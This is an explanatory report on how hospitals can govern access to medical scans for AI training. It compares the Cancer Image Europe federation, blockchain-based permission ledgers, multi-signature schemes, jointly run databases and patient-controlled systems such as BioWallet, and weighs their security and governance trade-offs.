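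Garcia-Dias and colleagues tested whether two distant institutions could run the whole procedure. King's College London and Bangkok Dusit Medical Services, a Thai hospital group, used an open-source platform called FLIP to fine-tune and then evaluate a model that classifies chest X-rays. The software worked, and once a site has joined, a new project needs only one database query and an upload of the researchers' program. But the X-rays were synthetic, so the study needed no formal ethics review, and it offers little evidence of how readily hospitals would approve the use of real patients' scans. Garcia-Dias and colleagues note that a German imaging platform has reached all 38 of the country's university clinics, and that researchers have reported in detail on federated training with real scans across six of them.

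### Cancer Image Europe

Cancer Image Europe, a platform where researchers can find and use cancer scans and related clinical data, is the main working example of federation for medical images in Europe. The EUCAIM project (European Federation for Cancer Images) began building it in 2023. According to the European Society of Radiology's page *Cancer Image Europe*, the project has 95 member organisations, including hospitals, universities and companies. Hospitals join voluntarily by signing an agreement.

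The platform has grown quickly. In December 2024 it linked 57 datasets covering more than 47,000 people and had 86 registered users, according to EOC, a Cypriot organisation. By March 2026 it had 83 datasets covering 106,968 people, with more than 10 million images and 203 users from 16 countries, according to Martínez Martínez and colleagues. Another 167 data holders had expressed interest in joining. The project had therefore met its end-of-2026 target of 100,000 cases early, but was still far from its target of 60 million images. BreastSCan, a project assembling over a million breast images from nine countries, should add many more when it makes them available through the platform, according to Sapienza's *Pan-European Breast Image Platform for Advanced AI-based Breast Cancer Screening*.

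These totals make the platform look more federated than it is, because they include images that hospitals have copied to shared repositories. Martí-Bonmatí, Blanquer and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering cancer research in Europe*, call the design a hybrid. A hospital can keep its images and connect its own computers to the platform as a federated node, or it can deposit copies in one of two repositories called reference nodes.

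### A request from login to training

Suppose the nodule team applies through Cancer Image Europe, Hospitals A and C run federated nodes, and Hospital B has deposited copies of its scans in a reference node. The doctoral student can browse the catalogue of datasets without an account. To search in more detail, she registers with Life Science AAI, a login service for European life-science research that accepts her university account, and then asks to join EUCAIM's user group. EUCAIM's *Annex I. Registration of Users in the VO* explains that the platform's security team checks these requests by hand, and that members can see only aggregated data until they receive access to a dataset.

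She next runs a federated search to see how many suitable patients each dataset contains. She asks for chest CTs and narrows the search by diagnosis, age and sex. A central broker passes her query to the nodes. EUCAIM's *4. Detailed Architecture* describes a program called a mediator, which translates the query into the terms of each hospital's own database and sends back a count. If too few cases match, the service withholds the result. A count of one for a rare tumour in a woman of a given age could confirm to someone who knows her that she has cancer.

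The student selects the datasets she wants and applies through the negotiator, a program in which applicants and hospitals exchange documents and questions. The catalogue passes her selection to the negotiator, according to EUCAIM's *3. Components of the Platform*, so she does not have to describe the datasets again. Her application, which can go to several hospitals, sets out the study's purpose and methods, the cases and data fields it needs, the tools the team plans to use and the university's endorsement. EUCAIM's *Annex II. Dataset Access Templates* also requires a favourable report from an ethics committee, and individual hospitals may ask for more.

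EUCAIM's data access committee checks that the application is complete and obtains technical, scientific, and ethical and legal assessments. The committee can decide on Hospital B's scans by itself because they are in a reference node. For Hospitals A and C, the negotiator informs the hospitals, and the request needs their confirmation if their agreements with EUCAIM provide for it. These hospitals can question the team, discuss conditions and withdraw if the request does not suit them. Under EUCAIM's *2. Governance*, hospitals with federated nodes also help negotiate the conditions. A hospital that sends its images away therefore gives up much of its say over who uses them.

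Martínez Martínez (2025) warns in *EUCAIM's Legal Handbook for Data Protection Officers and Legal teams* that lead researchers usually have no authority to sign contracts for their institutions, so the university's legal representative must accept the agreed conditions. Every member of the team must also accept the security rules and promise not to re-identify anyone. EUCAIM can suspend or revoke a permission if a participant does not supply the required documents or fails its checks.

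The team can now start training. At Hospital A, the node runs the team's program in a container, a sealed package with everything the program needs to run. The program can read the scans but cannot change them, and it writes its results to a separate folder. The node makes only outgoing connections and sends back results such as model weights. Martí-Bonmatí and colleagues reported in early 2025 that EUCAIM had a prototype for federated learning with a central server, the arrangement in the three-hospital example.

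### Download, viewing in place or remote processing

EUCAIM's design lets a data holder choose among three access conditions. Full access lets a team download the scans. On-premises access lets it view and process them on the holder's computers, but not take away any data, including processed data. Restricted on-premises access lets it run authorised tools on the scans without seeing them. Holders can also limit on-premises access to a fixed period.

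The download option may rarely be available in practice. According to ESR, users cannot download data to personal devices, and Martínez Martínez and colleagues describe interfaces that prohibit data export. Both descriptions fit the two stricter conditions. A hospital that joins a federation mainly to avoid sending copies away would choose one of those conditions anyway.

Researchers who process scans without seeing them have the least opportunity to recognise a patient, but they can also miss mistakes. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe a faulty preparation step that fed sideways X-rays to their model. Every performance figure dropped, yet the software reported no error. Anyone able to open a few of the prepared images would have noticed the problem. EUCAIM's design partly addresses this by letting hospitals release a small sample, so that researchers can learn what the data look like and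 how the files are arranged. Hospitals may store their scans differently, so each would need to provide its own sample.

### Hospitals that cannot run a node

The most practical objection to federation is that not every hospital can run this software safely. A federated node needs computers, staff to maintain them and proof that they are secure. The equipment needed is modest, roughly a powerful workstation. EUCAIM's *6. User Guide for Data Holders* recommends at least 12 to 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory for a node that takes part in training, preferably with a graphics card. The British site in the FLIP study ran on a single desktop graphics card. Staff are harder to provide, because someone has to install the software, translate the hospital's records into EUCAIM's common terms and fix the node when it fails during a training run.

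A hospital with a federated node also has more paperwork. According to EUCAIM's *3. Onboarding Process*, it signs a data sharing agreement and must supply an assessment of the risks to patients' data and evidence of its computer security, such as an ISO 27001 certificate. A hospital that deposits copies signs a data transfer agreement instead, and the reference node supplies the security documents.

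To get around these difficulties, hospitals can join EUCAIM in stages. At Tier 1 a hospital only lists its datasets in the catalogue, at Tier 2 researchers can also search them for matching cases, and at Tier 3 approved users can process the images. Hospitals without a node can also install a ready-made "mini node", which runs on one computer if no more than about five people use it at once. It gives researchers a secure place to work on the hospital's data, but EUCAIM's guide still lists its connection to federated processing as future work. With the mini node as the guide describes it, a hospital could let the nodule team analyse its scans but could not join the training rounds.

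The remaining option is to deposit copies of the images in one of two reference nodes. One is at the Polytechnic University of Valencia and has 960 processor cores and 25 graphics cards. The other is a Dutch repository run by Health-RI. The nodes suit hospitals that cannot store research data themselves or want outside experts to label their scans. They also suit finished projects, whose collections might otherwise disappear when the funding ends. Hospitals that deposit copies can still attach restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use.

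Reference nodes make the platform more inclusive, but they weaken the case for federation because the platform has to persuade the least well-equipped hospitals to send copies of their images to a custodian. Those hospitals may well include the ones whose patients are missing from existing datasets. Without reference nodes, a federation would tend to train its models on patients of large teaching hospitals.

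### What remains central

Even hospitals with their own nodes depend on EUCAIM's central hub. EUCAIM runs the catalogue, search broker, negotiator and access committee, and it relies on one shared login service. It also keeps the list of approved programs, coordinates processing, monitors how people use the platform and traces data use on a private blockchain.

In EUCAIM's design, each hospital can either rely on the roles that a security manager at the hub assigns to approved users or set permissions on its own system. Only the second option gives the hospital the final say, because under the first, someone at the hub could admit a user the hospital has refused. The hub assigns a general role to everyone with approved access and a separate role for each hospital's data. A hospital that accepts the general role in effect lets the hub decide who gets in. If it accepts only the role for its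 own data, the decision applies to that hospital alone, but the hub still makes it.

FLIP had a similar gap. Each site's data access committee decides whether to join a project, and the platform blocks the project at any site that has not approved it. In the version that the British and Thai sites used, however, people with roles at the hub had the right to record an approval. The version released in September 2026 requires a site-level permission to record one, which the platform-wide administrator does not have. A system that keeps every image at its hospital can therefore still have the administrator account that worries Samaniego and colleagues, but designers can remove at least its power to record approvals without giving up the hub.

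Garcia-Dias and colleagues defend having a hub. They acknowledge that it concentrates the coordinating role in one institution and creates a single point of failure, but it also provides one place to record and audit approvals and spares small sites the work of running a system in which all members must coordinate as equals. Some federated systems have no hub. In Swarm Learning, the sites exchange updates directly and choose a new leader each round. Garcia-Dias and colleagues concede that a larger consortium of equal partners might reasonably prefer such a system.

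### Repeated reviews and inconsistent decisions

If every hospital decides for itself, the nodule team may face many reviews of the same project, as the New Zealand researchers did with public agencies. EUCAIM tries to reduce this burden by letting applicants submit one application in one place and having hospitals use common templates and agreements. This should cut the paperwork, but hospitals still decide separately and may ask their own questions. Martínez Martínez and colleagues, who helped build the platform, describe its procedures from experience but give no figures on how long applicants wait. At a consortium meeting in December 2025, members were still discussing practical problems with access, data transfer and federated processing, according to KPMI, an institute at the University of Latvia.

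Unanimous approval is also hard to get when each hospital decides separately. If each of ten hospitals independently approved 90% of sound projects, only about 35% of those projects would get approval from all ten. But a federation can go ahead with a project without the hospitals that refuse, and on average nine of the ten would take part.

Hospitals missing from the training data may differ from those included. Suppose a company wants to build the nodule detector and Hospital C bars commercial use. The company can train on scans from A and B, but those scans show few tuberculosis scars. Each hospital has made a defensible choice, but the detector will work less well for patients like those of Hospital C.

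EUCAIM's access committee limits how much decisions can vary by applying the same assessments to every application. Companies therefore cannot shop around on the platform for a careless approval, although they can still approach hospitals privately. Beyond this common minimum, EUCAIM deliberately lets hospitals differ, and some differences are justified. If Hospital C's patients agreed only to academic research, a uniform approval would break a promise to them. Inconsistency is a fault when two hospitals under the same law, with similar consent and similar scans, give different answers.

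### After the project

The European Commission's *European Cancer Imaging Initiative* schedules full operation of the platform for 2026 and expansion for 2027, but the EUCAIM project runs only through 2026. The planned successor is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, in which member states and their institutions would take part. An undated project poster by Gordebeke, Marti-Bonmati and colleagues reports letters of interest from 14 member states.

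The change should help with accountability as well as money. Martínez Martínez and colleagues explain that the EUCAIM consortium has no legal personality apart from its partners, so contracts have to specify who is responsible for each use of the data. A permanent body could sign agreements in its own name and take responsibility for what the hub does, while hospitals would remain responsible for their own decisions.

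Hospitals' decisions on access will matter less once the main rules of the European Health Data Space apply in March 2029. If Hospital C refuses the nodule team access to its scans on Cancer Image Europe, the team could then ask the access body in C's country for the same scans, and the hospital could not veto the request.

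## The case for a shared ledger without a single administrator

A custodian and a federation's hub both need somebody to run the accounts. Suppose Hospitals A, B and C share one list of permissions, which Hospital A administers. In March a thief gets the password to A's administrator account, and nobody notices until June. Every permission the account granted in those months is suspect, including permissions for scans at B and C, whose security was sound. Even without a theft, Hospital A might admit its own researchers more readily than B's, and B would have to trust A about what the list contained last week.

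Supporters of a consortium blockchain conclude that permissions should not depend on one account, and that peer institutions should not have to trust one member of the group. In the NIST report *Blockchain for Access Control Systems*, Hu (2022) makes the general case that a ledger's members can set policy rules jointly, that they all hold records that are hard to alter unnoticed, and that the system keeps working when one computer fails. Hu adds that traditional systems lack these properties "unless specifically implemented", which leaves open whether ordinary software could provide them.

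### The clearinghouse in the Image Share Network

Patel made an early version of this argument about the Image Share Network, which the Radiological Society of North America developed so patients would not have to carry their scans between doctors on discs. Hospitals uploaded scans to a clearinghouse that was run by an outside organisation and kept them for 30 days. Within that time, a patient could use a secret token to release the scans to a personal health record (an online account with an approved vendor) and then let a doctor see them there.

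Patel objects in *Secure and Decentralized Sharing of Medical Imaging Data via Blockchain Consensus* that the clearinghouse and the vendors gave thieves new places to attack, and that a breach of the clearinghouse would expose every scan passing through it. The operator could also limit which imaging centres and vendors took part. When Patel wrote, in about 2016, fewer than a dozen radiology centres were enrolling patients, and one of the four approved vendors also ran the clearinghouse. Fewer than 30% of the patients whose scans went to the clearinghouse ever downloaded them.

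The network was small, but these figures do not establish that the clearinghouse kept it small, since many patients may have had no use for their scans. The conflict of interest is a better argument. A vendor that controls entry to the network has a reason to keep other vendors out, and a hospital that administers permissions for its rivals has a reason to favour its own staff.

### How a ledger records permissions

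A blockchain is a list of entries that many computers, called nodes, each hold in full or in part. The nodes group new entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code computed from a block's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.

Suppose block 10 records that Hospital A admitted the doctoral student on 3 March, and someone at A later changes the date to 3 February. The hash of block 10 no longer matches the one stored in block 11. Rewriting block 11 to fit changes its hash too, so the forger would have to rewrite every later block. Even then, the forger has changed only A's copy, and the other hospitals still hold the original.

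The nodes also need a consensus mechanism, a way to agree on the next block. Under proof of work, they race to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the block. Under proof of stake, the system picks a node at random, with better odds for nodes that have invested more in the system. A closed group can use simpler methods because it knows its members.

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that applies its rules when called. Every node that runs it should reach the same result, so no single hospital's computer determines whether a request meets the rules. But the nodes check only that an entry follows the rules, so if someone with the right to admit users admits the wrong person, every node will still record the admission.

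### Patel's proposal

Patel's ledger has three kinds of entry. In the first, a hospital registers the web address from which it supplies scans. In the second, the hospital and a patient both sign an entry that links a scan to that patient. In the third, the patient signs an entry that allows a particular doctor to have the scan. The doctor then asks the hospital for the scan, and the hospital's computer checks the ledger and sends the scan directly. The ledger holds no images, only a hash of each scan's identification number. Because patients grant the permissions, the proposal is also part of the argument for patient control.

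Hospitals add the blocks under a form of proof of stake, in which a hospital's chance of adding the next block rises with the number of scans it has registered. To keep hospitals honest, a large payer such as the US Medicare programme would review each one's record on the ledger and adjust its payments to that hospital based on the review. The proposal removes the clearinghouse but still relies on a powerful central body to discipline the hospitals.

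Patel expects his scheme to be more prone to breaches overall than a central one, because every hospital must defend its own connection to an open network and every participant must guard a private key, the secret code used for signing. But one stolen key would probably expose far fewer people than a breach of the clearinghouse.

He is less enthusiastic about private blockchains, which admit only approved organisations. Somebody has to register the members, and once the members accept that intermediary, he finds the benefit of using a blockchain "somewhat questionable". This objection applies directly to a consortium of hospitals. NIST (2026), in background reading for a workshop, likewise lists control over who can participate among the components of a permissioned ledger. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who can admit a fourth hospital has much less power than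 someone who can open every scan, and the three existing hospitals could vote on new members.

### A role-based system on four nodes

Samaniego and colleagues built access control for computer-aided diagnosis, software that gives clinicians a second opinion on an image. Their original system had five parts: a web interface, an access control manager that checked permissions, a view provider that showed users the information meant for their role, an engine for training the AI, and a component that analysed images. The access control manager relied on an administrator account, which they called a superuser.

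Samaniego and colleagues kept the web interface and the two AI components but replaced the access control manager and the view provider with a consortium network running Ethereum, a blockchain platform that supports smart contracts. The blockchain stores roles and permissions but does not need to store the images. When a user makes a request, the diagnostic system sends the permission check to the network.

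The published extract of the smart contract is about a dozen lines long. It lists whether each account is a delegate. One function adds a delegate, another removes one, and each reports the change. The list has no field for a role, a purpose or an end date, so any such limits would have to be in code that Samaniego and colleagues did not print. The extract could record that the doctoral student has access, but not that her access is for nodule detection and ends in December.

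To test the system, they set up four Ethereum nodes on ordinary computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each and submitted 1,000 transactions in random groups. The network processed them in 100 blocks, taking 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per block. With an average of ten transactions per block, it handled roughly four to nine transactions a second.

Whether that is fast enough depends on how often the system has to check. If it checked once for each of the nodule team's 4,000 chest CTs, the checks would take 7 to 19 minutes in total. If each CT had 300 files and the system checked every file, the checks would take one and a half to four days. A sensible design would check once per project or per scan.

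Samaniego and colleagues argued for building the system because it would resist corruption, but their test measured only its speed. Hospitals would also want to know how it handles a stolen key, a dishonest member or a node that drops out, and the team reports no such trials. They conclude that the design does not affect the diagnostic system's overall performance, but they report only block times and do not compare the design with the part it replaced. They acknowledge that the times might differ with nodes in different places.

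### The contract's owner

Samaniego and colleagues conclude that their system "eliminates the superuser role", but the published code does not support this. The functions that add and remove delegates both carry the condition "onlyOwner". *JANUS* (2024), a paper on detecting risks in financial smart contracts, explains that this condition lets only the contract's owner call a function. The owner is a blockchain address, by convention that of whoever installed the contract. Samaniego and colleagues do not say whose address this is.

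If Hospital A holds the owner's private key, A is still the administrator. A thief who steals the key in March can add delegates until June, and the nodes at B and C will accept them all because each request carries a valid signature and follows the contract's rules. Consensus prevents a member from recording something the rules forbid, but it offers no protection here because the rules allow the owner to add delegates.

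The ledger would still make it easier to recover from the theft. Hospitals B and C would have their own copies of every change since March, in order, and could work out which permissions to review. With an ordinary list on A's server, the thief might have edited the history too. If someone at B or C were checking the ledger, they could also notice an unfamiliar new delegate on the day it appeared.

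Lamby, Zieglmeier and Ziegler (2023), in *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners*, describe the same problem in finance. They note that restricting who can call a function is standard good practice, but that each restriction creates an account worth stealing. They cite an industry report that attributes losses of $1.3 billion in 44 attacks during 2021 to such privileges. These figures are weak evidence of how often thieves would attack a medical ledger, because hospital permissions are not money, but a stolen key would work the same way.

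However, the owner's address can belong to a second contract that acts only when several institutions approve, so the owner does not have to be one person. If Samaniego and colleagues had this arrangement in mind, their claim would be much stronger, but they do not describe one.

### Proof of work among four computers

The four nodes used proof of work, which Samaniego and colleagues present as a way for institutions to validate permissions without trusting each other. Proof of work suits open networks, where one person can set up a thousand nodes, so influence can't sensibly depend on the number of nodes. Nodes instead compete for influence using computing power, which costs money.

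Four hospitals that know each other could have one vote each. Proof of work instead gives the most influence to the hospital with the most computing power. If each hospital ran one equally powerful machine, each would add about a quarter of the blocks. If Hospital A added four more, it would have five of the eight machines and could outpace the others, replacing recent blocks with its own version. It could not forge Hospital B's signature, but it could leave out an entry, such as one that removes one of its own researchers from the list of delegates. The machines in the test were ordinary computers, so adding four would not cost a hospital much.

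The public Ethereum network stopped using proof of work in 2022, and a consortium has even less reason to use it. Replacing it would not affect the rest of the design, but it would not solve the owner problem either, because the consensus mechanism determines who adds blocks, not who may grant permissions.

### Several signatures in place of one

The most direct way to share the owner's power is multi-signature approval, in which the contract acts only after a set number of key holders have signed. For three hospitals with one key each, the choice of number matters a great deal:

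| Who must sign | A thief steals one key | A hospital loses its key |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner | If it is the owner's key, the thief can grant access to all the scans | If it is the owner's key, nobody can change permissions |
| Any two of the three | The thief needs a second key | The other two can carry on |
| All three | The thief needs both other keys | Nobody can change permissions |

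Requiring two of three gives good protection against both problems. If p is the chance that a thief gets a given hospital's key within a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least two of the three is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 2%, this comes to about 0.12%, against 2% for a single owner. But the thefts may not be independent. If one contractor looks after all three keys, a single break-in at the contractor could be enough, which would remove most of the benefit.

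Lamby and colleagues also say that multi-signature approval reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because attackers have sometimes obtained several keys. In their example, attackers stole $625 million from the Ronin network in March 2022 after compromising a privileged user's keys and abusing the signature of a second body, the Axie DAO. The researchers add that collecting signatures makes a system less convenient and slower to react. The delay hardly matters when the nodule team is waiting to start, but it is a problem when a hospital needs to shut out an intruder, so the hospitals could require two signatures to grant access and only one to suspend it.

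A two-of-three rule also lets Hospitals A and B outvote C. If the contract covers everyone's scans, they could open C's archive to a company that C has refused. The contract could instead require signatures from the hospital that holds the scans and one other hospital. C would keep its veto, and someone who stole only C's key still could not approve access. Votes by all members could be reserved for shared matters, such as admitting a fourth hospital or changing the contract.

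Bartakke, Salunke and Rathod note in *Blockchain integrated AI framework for secure data sharing* that access rules in smart contracts are hard and expensive to alter once in place. This is partly intentional, since it prevents anyone from quietly rewriting them. But consent rules, laws and research projects all change, and each change would need new code, a check of that code and the members' agreement to adopt it.

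All these safeguards depend on the hospitals' archives checking the ledger before they release scans. If an archive still sends scans to any program that connects through DICOM's standard retrieval services, a user can bypass the smart contract. Each hospital's archive administrator can also access that hospital's scans regardless of what the ledger contains.

### The European Society of Radiology's view

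In the European Society of Radiology (ESR) white paper, Kotter, Marti-Bonmati and colleagues (2021) call blockchain "an extremely powerful technology" and urge radiologists to help develop it. For AI, they are mainly interested in crediting contributors. A ledger could record which patients supplied the scans, which radiologists labelled them and which company built the model, so that they could all share in any profits. The researchers hope this would persuade more people to contribute and so relieve the shortage of labelled images.

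The white paper also suggests that engineers could retrace how a model learned by going back through the chain. This would work only if somebody had recorded each version of the data and the model, and an ordinary archive could hold those records too. The paper surveys possible uses and does not test any of them.

Kotter and colleagues include a table comparing blockchain with a traditional database. It lists permanent records, many copies and agreement by a majority of members as advantages of blockchain, and speed and low cost as advantages of the database. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it describes the database as having one central authority and a single point of failure. Many organisations keep copies of a database at several sites, and they can configure a database to accept new entries but no edits.

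The white paper also explains that a forger would have to change more than 51% of the copies on a network of thousands of nodes. In a consortium of four hospitals, that is three copies, so the protection depends mostly on whether the hospitals are independent of each other.

Martí-Bonmatí later helped to design Cancer Image Europe, which uses its private blockchain to trace data use and not to decide on access.

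### What newer designs changed

Designs from 2026 generally put less on the blockchain. *ChainLearn* (2026) uses medical imaging as its example of federated learning among unequal hospitals. It criticises earlier systems for implying that a blockchain could coordinate the models themselves, which are far too large. Its own ledger stores hashes of the model and the test data, two performance figures and a label for the model type.

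Several newer designs replace Ethereum and proof of work with Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for closed groups. In Fabric, the members' nodes run the smart contract, separate servers order the transactions, and the nodes then record the result. Each participant needs an identity certificate. According to *Ensuring end-to-end privacy in IoT-based healthcare systems*, reaching consensus this way takes fewer resources than on public platforms.

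*PQ-FundusChain* (Kirubakaran and Vijayarajan, 2026) applies Fabric to retinal photographs, which clinics send to specialists to check for diabetic eye disease. The clinic encrypts each photograph and stores it outside the ledger. The ledger stores the photograph's hash and location, the access policy and an encrypted copy of its decryption key. Together these take up about 4.8 kilobytes, regardless of the photograph's size.

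Their smart contract uses attribute-based access control and adds a score for each request:

R = 0.5T + 0.3A + 0.2L

T measures the user's record of good behaviour, A measures how closely the request fits the usual pattern, and L measures how trustworthy the user's location is, each from 0 to 1. In their example, access requires a score of at least 0.7. A specialist at a known site scores 0.89 and gets the photograph. Someone using valid credentials from an unknown place, in an unusual burst of requests, scores 0.43 and is refused. This improves on a list of delegates because a stolen account no longer gets access automatically.

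The design still has a registration authority that verifies people's identities and issues their certificates, and Kirubakaran and Vijayarajan assume it is trustworthy. Someone who corrupted it could certify an impostor as an eye specialist. In their simulation, users start with a trust score of 0.6. An impostor with that score who made requests at the expected rate from a trusted network would score 0.80 and pass. Unlike a superuser, the authority cannot grant access directly, but it can certify false identities that the contract will accept.

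They found that the contract took a quarter of a millisecond to run, or about 4,000 requests a second on one node. These figures exclude ordering, consensus and network time, so they are not comparable with Samaniego and colleagues' four to nine requests a second.

Jeon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Medical Data Sharing with Off-chain Storage and View-based Access Control*, look for such hidden central points in 13 earlier medical blockchain systems. By their count, nine needed a central server, for example to issue encryption keys or to re-encrypt data for each recipient. Their own system, VASCO, has no such server. Whoever creates a collection of data, called a view, owns it and can add or remove users. Owners control only the views they create, so a thief with Hospital A's key could open A's views but not those of Hospitals B and C. This addresses much of the original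 complaint about one corrupted account.

VASCO's tests are less decentralised than its design. In the laboratory, Jeon and colleagues used one ordering server, which also provided the cloud storage. Such a server cannot forge a member's signature, but it can delay or omit requests, and everything stops if it fails. The team then ran 21 nodes on Amazon's managed blockchain service and found no significant slowdown compared with two or nine. This is encouraging evidence that the design can scale, but a test on one company's service provides little evidence of how 21 hospitals would run their own nodes.

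The people who run a consortium have received less attention than its software. *Ethical AI in Healthcare* proposes that members of a medical blockchain oversee it collectively, but the main actors in its simulation are a patient, a healthcare provider and a researcher, so it does not test whether institutions could reach agreement. Esperança, Galvão and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating medical imaging datasets with blockchain wallets*, describe a design for chest X-rays in which institutions run the nodes but patients control the permissions.

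### An ordinary database run jointly

Sceptics reply that the hospitals could get most of these benefits from a conventional database. Suppose a contractor hosts one for Hospitals A, B and C. The software accepts new entries but no edits, each entry includes a hash of the one before, and every hospital receives a copy. Every night, the hospitals compare their latest hashes. The hospital that holds the scans and one other hospital must digitally sign each permission, and the holding hospital's archive verifies both signatures before it releases anything.

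The contractor's administrator could not create a valid permission, because the hospitals keep the signing keys. The administrator also could not alter an old entry without the nightly comparison exposing it. Hashes and signatures provide these protections without requiring a blockchain.

The contractor could still refuse to enter a permission, or switch the database off. On a ledger with several ordering servers run by different organizations, the other members could carry on. This is a modest advantage for research, because the hospitals have their own copies and could move to another host, and a few days' delay would do the nodule project little harm. By using the contractor's database, they would also avoid running a node at every site, which some hospitals would struggle to staff, and the legal difficulty of erasing entries from a ledger.

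A shared ledger is even less useful when its members answer to the same management. *A hybrid blockchain migration framework for converting traditional databases* describes a prototype that adds a Fabric ledger to a hospital's existing database to keep a record that is hard to alter unnoticed. The ledger's six members are departments, such as radiology and the pharmacy, and it has one ordering server. A hospital's management can already settle disputes between its departments, and could keep a protected copy of the log elsewhere.

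The case for a ledger is strongest when the members are rivals and will not accept any common host. Owkin, a medical AI company, once made this case for Substra, its federated learning software. In *federated learning in healthcare building trust through traceability*, Owkin explains that competing drug companies wanted assurance about their valuable data. It presents the Fabric ledger, along with other security measures, as protection against attacks through other partners and Owkin itself.

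Substra has since moved away from that ledger. The project archived its Fabric component, *hlf-k8s*, in February 2024 and no longer maintains it. Substra's coordinating service, which its instructions describe as the "single source of truth" for the participating organisations, keeps its records in Postgres, a conventional database, when it runs in standalone mode. The archive notice gives no reason, so it is not evidence that the ledger failed. But if software built for rival drug companies can run on an ordinary database, hospitals that already cooperate should probably try one first.

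## The case for control by patients

With a custodian, a federation or a ledger run by hospitals, institutions decide who may use the nodule team's chest CTs, and patients can at most object. Advocates of patient control want patients to decide instead. Their simplest argument is that the scans show patients' own bodies and that patients suffer most if the scans are exposed. If a hospital releases scans carelessly, it may be fined, but a patient's employer may learn about a tumour.

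*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) argues that an ethics committee's assessment cannot replace the patient's own. Exposure can cause shame or anxiety even if nobody misuses the information, and research can do harm without any breach, for example by stigmatising a group. People weigh these risks differently. A committee can judge whether the nodule project is safe by ordinary standards, but it can't know that one patient would gladly help any cancer research while another objects to products that poorer countries cannot afford. Ploug still wants committees to catch dangers that patients overlook.

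Ploug also worries about trust. He cites studies in which 12% to 15% of patients withheld information from health care staff because of privacy concerns, which can harm both their treatment and later research. These studies don't show that asking for consent would have made the patients more open.

Patients can also connect scans that hospitals hold separately. *Attitudes Toward Blockchain Technology in Managing Medical Information* describes how hospitals store different fragments of a patient's record. Suppose a woman had a chest CT at Hospital A two years ago and another at Hospital B last month. Together, the scans would show whether a nodule has grown, an important sign of cancer. But if each hospital replaced her name with its own code, the nodule team would not know both scans were hers unless she told them. This is a good argument against leaving control to separate hospitals, but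 a weaker one against a custodian, who could match the records before removing her name.

### Permission for care and permission for training

A patient who wants a second opinion shares a few scans with one doctor and has good reason to answer the doctor's request quickly. The nodule team needs 4,000 chest CTs, possibly from 4,000 people, few of whom will benefit from the detector themselves. The team must reach all of them, explain the project and track who has changed their mind. A system that works well for second opinions may therefore fail for AI training, and the two designs below were built mainly for sharing individual patients' images.

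### Encrypted scans in distributed storage

In *Blockchain-Based Distributed Patient-Centric Image Management System*, Jabarulla and Lee (2020) propose that patients hold the keys to their own scans. An Ethereum smart contract manages permissions. The scans are stored in the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network of computers that find each file by its hash instead of its location. Each participant has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a file for them, and a private key, which only they can use to open it.

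To store a scan, the patient gives the radiologist a public key. The radiologist encrypts the scan with this key, uploads the file to IPFS and gives the patient the file's hash. The patient then creates a contract that records the hash, the patient's Ethereum address and a short description of the scan. The radiologist verifies this entry so that nobody else can claim the same scan.

To get the scan, the doctoral student sends a request through the contract and includes her public key. If the patient agrees, he downloads the file, decrypts it with his private key, encrypts it again with the student's public key and uploads the new version. He records his approval in the contract, and the student can then download and decrypt the file.

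The patient can later remove the student from the list of approved users, but this changes only the contract, and the student can still open any file encrypted for her. Jabarulla and Lee regard the removal as a record that she no longer has a legal right to the scan, and acknowledge that their system cannot protect a scan once someone has decrypted it.

They tested the system on one desktop computer with anonymised sample images and an Ethereum test network. No patients took part. The contract correctly handled an approval, a refusal and two permission checks, and most entries took 5 to 17 seconds to record. Creating a contract, requesting access and approving it cost about 18 cents at the prices they assumed. That would be about $730 for 4,000 patients, which is affordable, but patients would have to pay part of it in cryptocurrency.

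Jabarulla and Lee also found their system faster than a commercial cloud archive. Downloading 1,142 images took 6.19 seconds, compared with 19.43 seconds for the archive. Their upload result is less plausible, because they report uploading what appear to be 100 megabytes in 5.31 seconds, and the connection they describe would have needed about 14 seconds. They probably stopped timing before all the files had left their computer.

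For AI training, the patients' work is a bigger problem than speed. All 4,000 would have to download, decrypt, re-encrypt and upload their scans by hand, then do it again for the next team. Each round would also add another copy to the network. To save storage, Jabarulla and Lee suggest limiting how many requests a patient may approve in a given period, but this would block research that patients were willing to support. *Zero-Trust Medical Image Sharing* (2025) criticises the system's delays and instead has computers near the hospitals encrypt and decrypt the scans. This would spare patients the work, but they would have to trust whoever runs those computers.

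### BioWallet

Esperança and colleagues ask much less of patients. Their system, BioWallet, is a phone app in which patients manage permissions while institutions look after the images. It relies on three standards:

- A decentralised identifier is a digital identity that its owner controls with a private key, without needing an account at a particular hospital.
- A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about someone, for example that she is a radiologist.
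- FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging health records between computer systems.

The patient first approves a consent in the app. It specifies who may access what type of data, for what purpose and between which dates. The app saves the signed consent outside the ledger and records only its hash, scope and relevant times on the ledger.

When a clinician wants an X-ray, her software sends her credentials and the request to a gateway run by an institution. The gateway checks a smart contract for a current consent that covers the request. If there is one, the ledger records the access and the gateway issues a link that soon expires. A FHIR server provides the clinical details and points to the X-ray, which stays encrypted in separate storage. If the patient revokes the consent, later requests fail.

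Patients must still trust the gateways, because a compromised gateway could release images without consulting the contract. Esperança and colleagues propose comparing the gateways' logs with the ledger. This would expose a simple bypass, but it might not expose one if somebody also falsified the gateway's log.

Their dataset contained 220 chest X-rays from 110 intensive-care patients in Portugal with COVID-19 and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. They created synthetic test cases by combining the anonymised X-rays with altered clinical data. Three clinicians retrieved ten cases each, taking an average of 4.2 seconds with BioWallet and 12.8 seconds with the hospital's usual procedure. The contract took 1.73 seconds to check consent, and the system blocked all five unauthorised requests that the researchers had prepared. Three of these came from users with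 the wrong role, and two relied on expired or revoked consent.

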